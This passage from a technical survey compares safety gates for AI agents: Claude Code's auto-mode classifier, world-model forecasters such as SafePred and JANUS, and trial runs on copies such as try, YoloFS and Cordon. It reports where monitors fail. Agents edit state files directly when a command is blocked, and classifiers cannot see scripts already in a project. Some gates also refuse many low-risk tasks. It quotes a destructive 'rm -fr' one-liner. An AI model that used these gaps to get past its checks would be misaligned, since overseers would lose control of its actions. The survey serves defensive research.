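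Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding repository visibility, git status and data-handling rules. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to the withheld attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing. But Anthropic was Apollo's partner in this work. The attacks were also synthetic and unusually malicious, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

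These additions cover only the kinds of facts that somebody knew would matter. The classifier can't learn from `git status`, for example, which billing program reads a database table once a quarter.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks designed to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for DevOps work, which involves deploying and running software. Each request made the user's goal clear but left something open, such as which resources to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The researchers compared auto mode's decision on each of the 253 resulting actions with the correct decision.

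Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. When agents cleaning up old files couldn't use the expected command, they often edited the system's state files directly, with the same effect. In these cleanup tasks, auto mode allowed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it allowed 70.3% of those it should have stopped. It also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

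Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They made every request ambiguous, while most real requests probably aren't. Their figure is more relevant to a user who often gives instructions like "clean up old branches". They published it in April 2026, before Anthropic announced the additional facts and the hardening, so the current version may do better.

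In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of auto mode in October. They used the official Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so their results apply more to auto mode's design and instructions than to the product Anthropic ships. On SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can easily go wrong, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all, though the confidence intervals overlap.

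In the other benchmark, the harmful code was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request, files and command, but with harmless code inside the tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins, so it blocked harmful commands no more often than harmless ones. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent's commands.

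In one case, a user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command did the migration but also dropped three tables, and auto mode allowed it. The classifier is instructed to evaluate a script's contents, but it can do so only when the agent has just written the script, because the text is then part of a tool call. If the tool was already in the project, the classifier receives neither the file nor the result of reading it.

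Wu and colleagues also tested whether giving their own approver more text would solve the problem. With only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. With the whole dialogue, including shortened tool results, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. The extra text mainly made the approver more likely to block tasks in both groups.

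## World models that predict the next state

A world model predicts the state of the environment after an action. A gate built on one first predicts what a command such as `make migrate` would do, for example that the migration will run and delete three tables. It then checks that outcome against a policy, such as a rule against deleting data that the user did not mention. An action classifier, by contrast, can block the command without stating what it would do.

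Separating the two steps makes errors easier to trace. If the gate wrongly allows the migration, an engineer can check whether the forecast missed the loss of the tables or the policy allowed it. But the separation doesn't supply missing facts. A world model without access to the migration script has no better basis for predicting the loss of the tables than a classifier has for blocking the migration.

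### How SafePred works

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for computer-using agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Their main example is an agent that has to get a Python project running. Nobody has told it to create a virtual environment (a separate installation for one project), so it changes the version of Python that the whole system uses. The project then runs and the change looks harmless, but it breaks the system's package managers and other important services that depended on the old version. Repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

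Before the agent starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of numbered policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal. SafePred then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. The world model, which is also a language model, receives a text version of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps.
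2. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, such as which windows will open.
3. It writes a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the task as a whole, including whether it will create obstacles or do something irreversible. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider that unreliable.
4. It lists the policies that the action would violate, with an explanation.
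5. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is 0.7 or lower, the action runs.
6. If the score is higher, the agent receives the explanation and a suggestion for a safer action. It revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In the Python example, the short-term prediction would be that the new version installs and the project starts. Only the long-term prediction, that system services will break, justifies blocking the change. A language model can plausibly make that prediction because many people have written about this mistake. Its training data is much less likely to cover a dependency inside one company.

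SafePred's risk score depends on which policies an action violates, not on how much harm the action would do. In each of the four cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the blocked action scores 0.8 and its replacement scores 0. One blocked action would have emailed the task's instructions to a stranger. Another would have wasted a few seconds by clicking "Edit bookmark" after the agent had already tried that several times. Like auto mode's classifier, SafePred therefore gives an operator no estimate of harm to compare with a limit.

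### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, desktop tasks that can go wrong through planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes, and on WASP, where attackers plant instructions on websites. They used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The comparison included HarmonyGuard, which also ran on Qwen3-Max but evaluates the agent's output without predicting later states.

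| Protection | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent completed more tasks with SafePred than without it, so SafePred must do more than block actions. Some of the improvement probably comes from the goal policy and the advice, which redirect an agent that is stuck or has followed a planted instruction.

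The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. With no protection, the agent complied with policy in 41 of them (93.2%). SafePred raised this to all 44, an improvement of three tasks. The general safety prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction from SafePred, compliance fell back to about 93%, which suggests that this prediction accounted for the three-task improvement. Their table gives a completion rate of 35.0% for the long-term tasks with SafePred, but this repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. The other published figures imply 25.0%, compared with 22.7% with no protection.

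Chen and colleagues also had several systems label individual actions from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe actions. The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 89.4% of the time and raised false alarms on 2.5%. Predicting the outcome first therefore made little difference to detection on this benchmark, but all of its attacks do their harm immediately, so there was little to gain from looking ahead.

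Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version, SafePred-8B, on 1,575 predictions that larger models had generated on OS-Harm, then tested it on the same benchmark. They split the predictions between training and validation but describe no set of tasks held out for the final test, so its 94.0% compliance rate is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar tasks. The general safety prompt achieved a slightly higher rate, 95.0%, but the agent completed more tasks with SafePred-8B.

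### Other forecasters

Several other systems use the same idea with different kinds of forecast. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate mobile phones. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to forecast the rest of a task and to judge whether it is safe. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a list of numbers. The *DreamGuard* paper also describes two related systems, SafeMCP and Pro2Guard.

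| System | What it predicts | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and the effect on the task, in words | Before an action, by sending it back for revision |
| SeerGuard | The next screen, in words | Before the task or before an action, by ending the task |
| JANUS | A summary of the rest of the task, in words | Before an action, by blocking it |
| DreamGuard | The next state as numbers, with two risk scores | Before an action, by holding or blocking it |
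| SafeMCP | Results of possible actions in the agent's environment | Before an action, by removing tools or stepping in directly |
| Pro2Guard | The probability of a later violation | While the agent runs, before the predicted violation |

SeerGuard's forecasts of the next screen are fairly accurate. Given a screen and an action, its model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about what would appear next, compared with 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing. But better screen prediction doesn't always mean better recognition of danger. Yu and colleagues also tested a model trained only to predict phone screens, which predicted them slightly better than the general model it was built from but missed more of the risky tasks.

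SeerGuard made agents much safer but also led to many more refusals of low-risk tasks. The benchmark has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, and Yu and colleagues summarize the results in combined scores. Those scores imply that, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from about 37% to 13% and raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from about 1% to 22%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, high-risk completions fell from 46% to 16% and low-risk refusals rose from 0% to 26%. SeerGuard ends the task after one unsafe label, so a false alarm leaves the agent no chance to try something else.

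JANUS is designed to prevent harm that depends on something the agent did much earlier. In one example, an agent has set up graphics software that works only with an older driver, and later plans to update the driver in order to train a model. The update is routine, but it would break the earlier setup. The guard model, Vanguard, writes a summary of what it predicts will happen in the rest of the task, then uses that summary to judge the situation. Xiong and colleagues trained it on about 75,000 examples from simulated tasks, with labels from GPT-5.5. Across four benchmarks, Vanguard reduced the average share of cases that ended in a successful attack or other unsafe outcome from 39.7% with no guard to 7.1%. On the one benchmark that also measured ordinary tasks, the agent completed 68.0% of them with or without Vanguard.

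During training, each forecast earned a reward that combined two scores:

(1 − λ) × similarity to what really happened + λ × usefulness for the safety judgment

Equal weights gave the best balance. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded similarity alone, the agent completed only 35.1% of ordinary tasks, and unsafe outcomes on three of the benchmarks averaged 14.5% instead of 7.2%. A forecast can match most of what happens and still omit the event that matters for safety.

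DreamGuard is much faster because it uses a small neural network instead of generating text. The network keeps a running numerical summary of the task, updates it for the proposed action and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action is hazardous, and the other whether the agent is heading toward a hazard. A check takes about 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues set the blocking thresholds from the scores of tasks known to be safe, so that only a chosen share of similar tasks would trigger a false alarm.

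On held-out tasks from the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs, with false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77%, with false alarms on 10% to 29%. A threshold set on one kind of work evidently doesn't have the same false-alarm rate on another. DreamGuard also lacks the main practical advantage of a world model, because an engineer can't read its numerical state to find out which consequence it predicts.

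Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on the same four benchmarks, where it caught only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. These figures come from a competitor, and Chen and colleagues hadn't designed SafePred for any of the four benchmarks. The figures still suggest that SafePred's near-perfect compliance on OS-Harm and WASP doesn't carry over to other kinds of task.

Pro2Guard uses probabilistic model checking, a method that calculates the chance of reaching a bad state in a system whose moves have known probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent about to clean up branches checks whether they have been merged 90% of the time and deletes them immediately 10% of the time. If it loses somebody's work in 1% of the first cases and 20% of the second, the overall chance is:

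0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

A gate could compare this 2.9% with a limit, and update the estimate once the agent has made the check. The arithmetic is exact, but the result is only as good as the states and probabilities used. Lin and colleagues point out that people have to define the states by hand. If nobody has defined a state for "this branch holds the only copy", the calculation can't include it.

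### Optional and binding forecasts

The developers mostly measured whether agents behaved more safely when using their system. These measurements don't show whether the forecasts were correct, or whether correct forecasts caused the improvement. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines these questions separately.

They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecaster. In the second, it could ask for a forecast of a proposed action but was free to ignore it. In the third, forecasts were binding. The gate checked each eligible action, sent blocked actions back for revision, and checked every revision. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and each model normally forecast its own actions.

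Four models acted in two environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about which tools, records and information each agent may use. Its adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Its "confirmed safe" figure is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the available checks confirmed that it did so safely.

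| Acting model | Forecasts | Workflows: policy adherence | Workflows: task completion | Household: task success | Household: confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | binding | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | none | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
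| | binding | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | binding | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | binding | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

Binding forecasts raised policy adherence in the digital workflows by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four models. Task completion hardly changed for Gemini, but fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT. On the household tasks, confirmed safe success rose by 12.6 points for Gemini, fell by 7.1 for GLM and changed little for the other two. The share of GPT's actions that failed doubled, from 6.1% to 12.7%.

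Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT never used the forecasting tool on the household tasks, yet its confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, although the instructions about the tool might have. The adherence score also varies between runs. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without forecasts three times, as baselines for different comparisons, and it scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that 2-point spread.

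Optional forecasts helped little, as did an optional simulator for agents playing puzzle games. In the digital workflows, the models requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of tasks. They changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but they corrected unsafe actions at a recorded rate of only 0% to 20%. In one run, an agent requested a forecast before filing a compliance report because filing could not be undone. The forecast put the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report, which the benchmark recorded as a violation of an access rule.

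The tradeoff between adherence and task completion remained when a different model made the forecasts. With Qwen as the agent, binding forecasts from Gemini raised adherence by 2.7 points and those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7, compared with 8.3 points from Qwen's own forecasts. Task completion fell by one to three points with both Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Binding forecasts also raised average token use per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the digital workflows (6.3 times as many) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks (3.2 times as many). Each check sends the task's history and policies to the forecaster again, and each blocked action leads to another proposal and another check. Optional forecasts roughly doubled token use in the workflows and barely changed it in the household tasks, where the models seldom called the forecaster.

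The developers' own systems add less overhead. SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on OS-Harm, and tasks took about three times as long. SeerGuard adds roughly 3,400 tokens and 1.7 seconds to each step, though its average task was slightly shorter because it ended some tasks early.

### Forecasting further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts against recorded runs, whose later actions and violations were already known. Seven models predicted whether a particular future step would be risky. The steps ranged from the proposed action itself to five actions later in the workflows and two actions later in the household tasks. Each forecast covered only one step, so a correct warning about step three didn't count as a warning about step four.

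The most important measure here is recall, the share of risky steps that the forecaster identifies. High accuracy can hide poor recall. If 5 of 100 steps are risky, a forecaster that labels every step safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Zhao and colleagues found milder cases of this, where accuracy was fairly high but recall was weak.

The researchers plot recall by horizon instead of tabulating it. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action even though accuracy stayed fairly stable. In the digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was lower at every later horizon than for the proposed action, whichever policies and forecasting method the researchers used. The decline was uneven, and a few of the household curves recovered at the last horizon. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had steadier recall than most when it predicted the later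 step directly.

A model can predict a later step directly, or it can first predict each step in between. When Qwen had the full policies and predicted at the furthest horizon, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall than direct prediction but caught fewer of the risky steps. Models also tended to catch fewer of the risky steps when they received only general safety guidance, or rules extracted from other tasks, than when they received the policies for the task at hand.

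The forecaster also has to predict the agent's next actions, so a low score at long horizons reflects real uncertainty about those actions as well as poor forecasting.

JANUS shows a similar weakness despite being trained specifically for foresight. When Vanguard could see only the first quarter of a run, unsafe outcomes on three benchmarks averaged 28.0%. The average fell to 17.5% with half of the run, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it. Most of Vanguard's protection therefore comes from recognizing danger when the harmful action is near. That is enough to block a deletion, but it may be too late if the agent is halfway through a plan that can't be completed safely.

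### Changing the forecasts on purpose

To find out whether the content of a forecast affects what the agent does, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the binding condition. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole forecast so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones safe. These are the results for Qwen in the digital workflows, for the conditions with published figures:

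| Forecast | Policy adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Reversed forecasts produced the highest adherence of the four. Most actions that an agent proposes are harmless, so a gate with reversed forecasts blocks most of them and allows only the few that the forecaster considers risky. The agent then breaks few rules because it does very little. With reversed forecasts, GLM scored 87.4 for adherence and 19.8 for completion, and Gemini scored 100.0 and 4.7. A high adherence score alone therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

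When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecaster's explanation with unrelated text, Qwen still stayed within the rules but completed fewer tasks, presumably because it didn't know what to change. They argue that safety gains can persist when the content of a forecast is corrupted, but they kept the forecaster's original judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate still blocked the actions that the forecaster had identified. Removing the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text or damaging it raised adherence to the rules for GLM but lowered it for Gemini, and both completed fewer tasks.

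Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action on a copy of the environment. Violations continued even though the gate had accurate information about the next step. Adherence was about the same as with normal forecasts for Qwen and GLM, at 84.7 and 73.8, but rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini, with no loss of task completion.

One household run shows that a correct forecast can still fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The forecaster predicted the danger, the gate blocked the action, and the agent followed the advice to switch off the strip. This failed because the simulated strip had no switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The new forecast mentioned that the strip was still live, but it put the risk at 0.45 on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate allowed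 the action because the risk was below the 0.7 threshold, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

### Comparing the developers' results with the study

The reversed forecasts suggest one way to inflate a safety score. This could explain the part of SeerGuard's safety that came with many more refusals of low-risk tasks. It doesn't fit SafePred or JANUS, because agents completed more tasks with SafePred than without it, and as many with Vanguard as with no guard.

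Two of the developers also tested whether the forecast helps. When Xiong and colleagues removed Vanguard's written forecast, average unsafe outcomes on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 68.0% to 55.7%. When they supplied a summary of what actually happened later, unsafe outcomes fell to 5.2%. The first result is partly due to the model losing an input it was trained with. The second is better evidence because it shows that a more accurate forecast leads to better decisions. In DreamGuard, removing the next-state prediction hardly changed the share of unsafe runs caught on one benchmark but raised false alarms from 9.8% to 25.4%.

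These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who tested general-purpose models with SafePred's forecasting method and didn't test Vanguard or DreamGuard. In both systems, a trained guard makes the decision, so protection doesn't depend on the agent understanding a warning. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that binding forecasts improved adherence in the digital workflows more reliably than optional ones.

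The study weakens the claim that world models protect against delayed harm, which is the developers' main argument for them over classifiers. SafePred's evidence for this claim comes from only three tasks, Vanguard does best when the harmful action is close, and recall tends to fall after the first step. Developers could make a stronger case by publishing recall at each horizon, along with results from a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. If the random gate produced nearly the same safety score, the improvement would not be due to the forecasts.

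## Running the action on a copy first

A trial run of `make migrate` on a copy of the database would show that three tables were missing, even if the gate could not read the migration script. A trial run takes as long as running the program, but no method can always predict a program's effects much faster than that. The action does not always have to run twice, because some systems let the gate keep the results of a trial run it approves.

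### Four kinds of trial

The kind of trial run that takes the least work is a preview that the tool itself computes. Terraform, which sets up cloud servers from a written description, has a `plan` command that compares the description with what already exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, offers a server-side dry run, in which the server checks a request and fills in default values as usual but doesn't save the result. These previews show what the servers' settings would become, but not whether the company's website would still work with them.

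Many commands have no built-in preview, and when one exists, its accuracy depends on the code its developer wrote for it. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues compared the built-in previews of five Linux commands with what the commands did. Four matched, apart from one difference in wording. The fifth, for the copying program `rsync`, left out changes to a log file.

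A database transaction is a group of changes that the database keeps or cancels together. The gate can start a transaction, run the agent's `DELETE` command, count the missing rows and roll everything back. The count includes rows in other tables that the database deletes automatically because they depend on the rows the command deleted. In PostgreSQL, the gate can also try `DROP TABLE customer_regions` this way, though programs that need the table must wait until the rollback. In MySQL, the same command takes effect immediately and a rollback can't restore the table, so the designer has to know which database the agent is using.

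A file-system overlay places an empty, writable layer on top of the real files. A program can read the real files through this layer, but anything it writes goes into the layer, and deleting a file only adds a marker that hides it. The research tool `try`, which Lamprou and colleagues describe, runs almost any Linux command on such an overlay. It then lists the changes, and the user chooses which to apply.

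A full copy can include running programs and services as well as files. For the remote branches, the gate could copy the whole repository, delete the branches in the copy, and list the commits that no remaining branch contains. This would reveal the unmerged work, whereas git's own preview of the deletion lists only the branch names. *TClone* (2026) describes a system that copies a live desktop so an agent can experiment in one version while the user keeps working in another. The system then merges the two.

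### A deletion with an empty path

In an example from Lamprou and colleagues, a language model writes a script called `delete.sh` that should clean up the folder it is in. The script has one line:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

The part inside `$( )` is supposed to produce the folder's full name. `$0` is the script's name as the user typed it, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it. If the user types `sh /home/ana/downloads/delete.sh`, this leaves `/home/ana/downloads`. The `cd` command enters that folder, `echo` prints its name, and `rm` empties it as intended.

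Now suppose the user is already in the folder and types `sh delete.sh`. There is no slash to cut at, so `${0%/*}` is still `delete.sh`. That is a file, not a folder, so `cd` fails and `echo` never runs. The path is empty, so the command becomes `rm -fr /*`, as in the Steam bug.

A static rule that checks the proposed command can check only `sh delete.sh`. A classifier that reads the script has to detect that a routine-looking line does damage only when the user starts the script in a certain way. Running `try sh delete.sh` makes the mistake obvious, because it runs the script on an overlay and reports that `/home`, `/etc` and other top-level folders are gone, which on an ordinary computer means many thousands of files. A gate could block this with a simple rule against deleting anything outside the script's own folder. If the user rejects the changes, `try` discards the overlay and the real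 files are untouched.

The trial has to start the script exactly as the agent would. If the gate tested the script by calling its full path, the overlay would show a harmless cleanup, but the real run could still delete everything.

### What trial runs cost

Several research teams have built systems that can undo an agent's work, and most add little delay. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system for agents that holds back every file change until the user accepts it. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can undo one command without losing the rest. The system in *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of the agent's whole sandbox after each tool call. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that treats an entire task as one transaction. It keeps file changes in a separate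 copy and outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked them together.

| System | What it can discard | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| `try` | File changes | Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 10% to 90% longer |
| YoloFS | File changes, one command at a time | Reading and writing a large file stayed within 2% of normal speed |
| Planarian | Changes inside the sandbox | 1% longer on system administration tasks, under 3% on build tasks |
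| Cordon | File changes and unsent messages | Tasks took 23% longer when every request was approved, including the wait for approval |

Older methods add much more overhead. In the *Planarian* tests, full snapshots added 20% overhead to the administration tasks and 59% to the build tasks. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that a standard overlay fixes its layers when it starts, so a rollback can require restarting the agent's working process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds. DeltaBox switches layers while the process keeps running and rolls back in milliseconds.

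### Effects that nobody can discard

If an agent books a flight during a trial, the airline reserves a real seat. Sending an email or making a payment is just as final. The `try` project's page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that the tool is not a full sandbox and lets all network calls through. A user can turn the network off, but then a script that needs to download something will fail partway. The trial won't show what the rest of the script does.

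Cordon's outbox delays such effects instead of undoing them. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Because Cordon records that the summary came from the log, it can hold back the message before the key leaks.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows they had built, each with a harmful effect. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the test included no harmless workflows, it doesn't measure how often Cordon would block ordinary work. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, though, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

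An outbox also works only if the agent can continue without a reply. It can hold a notification until the end of the task, but an agent that needs an airline's booking number to continue has to make the booking first. Cordon's guarantees don't cover tools it can't monitor, such as unsupported plugins.

Reading a secret is irreversible too, because nobody can make the agent or an attacker forget it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, such as login keys. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 cases in which agents had misused files, including both incidents and demonstrated attacks. Among the cases where they could identify the operation, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deleting and 17% leaking secrets. An overlay could in principle have reversed the overwriting and deleting, or about five in six of these cases. But they collected only reports about files, so the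 figures leave out most harm done through emails, payments and outside services.

A trial may be able to cover a larger share of ordinary actions. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox, where most effects are changes to local files. The other 7% include the actions that need the network, so they probably account for much more than 7% of the risk.

### Differences between the copy and the original

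A copy can also misrepresent effects that it does capture. Inside `try`, a program appears to run as the computer's administrator, so it can ignore write protection that would stop it in a real run, but it may fail if it needs to switch to another user's account. Similarly, a database migration that takes a second on a small test copy might lock the live table for an hour.

A malicious program could check whether it is running in a trial and do harm only when it is not. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not against programs that deliberately work around it.

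Even a perfect copy shows only what happens during the trial. An overlay would list a line added to a shell's start-up file, for example, but not what that line will do later. If the gate drops `customer_regions` on a copy that includes the website, the website may fail within seconds, but the quarterly billing program won't have run yet. An engineer could set the copy's clock forward and start the billing program, but only if she knows it exists. The same limit applies when an agent keeps working after a successful trial. Zhao and colleagues found that violations still occurred later when a sandbox had verified the forecast of the next step.

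### The gap between check and use

Suppose a trial shows that a cleanup command will delete 12 temporary files. After the trial, but before the gate approves the command, a colleague saves a report in the same folder. If the gate then runs the command again on the real folder, the command deletes 13 files, including the report.

Applying the changes recorded in the trial is safer, because it deletes only the 12 files on the list. But the colleague can still lose work. If the command removed the whole folder, the overlay records one deleted folder, and applying that change deletes her report as well. If the trial rewrote a file that she has since edited, the new version replaces her edits. To prevent this, the gate has to check whether anything it is about to change has been changed since the trial began, and repeat the trial if so.

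Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 tasks for language-model agents, covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. They counted a task as potentially vulnerable if one tool call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed, as when an agent finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it. Fifty-six tasks met this definition, which doesn't require that anything actually changed between the two calls.

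They then tried three remedies, with GPT-4o as the agent:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Merging the two calls into one cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer stopped to interpret the first result.

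With all three remedies, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. Perhaps the monitor did the counting and missed most of the vulnerabilities.

The third remedy helps only when the gate's check is automatic. A gate can compare files and apply changes in a fraction of a second, but the gap may last minutes if a person has to read the list of changes first.

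Web pages are harder to protect than files. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a page can change while the model is deciding where to click, and that browsers offer no way to check the page and click in a single step. It recommends checking for relevant changes immediately before the click, which leaves less time for an unnoticed change but doesn't rule one out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on this problem, one of which found the weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

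### Judging the changes

A trial run removes the need to predict which files or rows an action will immediately change, as long as the copy is faithful and nothing changes before the real run. The gate still has to decide how much harm those changes would do and whether the user wanted them.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well an agent makes that judgment. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or a build script, also did hidden damage. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it received a list of the changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage. It undid the damage in eight projects. In one case, it noticed that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, found this unusual and went back to the earlier snapshot.

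In the other three projects, Claude saw the damage and accepted it. A deployment script had copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude considered normal for a deployment. An installation script had overwritten the project's settings, and Claude judged the new ones safe. YoloFS had not yet applied these changes, so a user could still have rejected them, but she would have needed to know that the old settings mattered.

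The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to notice than in a large project. Zhong and colleagues also tested the agent on 112 routine file tasks, and it completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. This suggests that the agent rarely undid changes the user wanted, although most of these tasks were single operations, such as copying a file, that left little to misjudge.

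A gate can also apply a numeric limit to the list of changes. Cordon blocks a cleanup command if it would delete more files than its policy allows, even when they are all in a folder the agent may use. But the number of files is a crude measure of harm, and long lists are hard for people to review. Lamprou and colleagues offer an add-on for `try` that has a language model summarize the changes, put the most important first and point out sensitive folders. The estimate of harm then depends on a model's judgment again, but the model works from a list of what the command actually did.

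## How wrong forecasts fail and what the errors cost

When a gate misses a harm or raises a false alarm, its forecast may have been wrong about the action's effect, how severe or likely that effect is, the state of the system, or what happens later. An operator who counts only missed harms and false alarms won't know which part of the forecast to fix.

### What the forecast got wrong

| Wrong part | Example | Forecasters most prone to it |
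|---|---|---|
| Effect | A database migration also drops three tables | Static rules, and classifiers that never read the script |
| Severity | The deleted settings file took somebody a week to write | Static rules, and trial runs that only count files |
| Probability | An agent expects 77% of its code changes to work, and 22% do | The acting agent |
| State | The job with the matching name belongs to a colleague | The acting agent, and classifiers that receive no tool results |
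| Horizon | A billing program fails three months later | World models and trial runs |

Trial runs are also prone to errors about the state if something changes between the trial and the real run.

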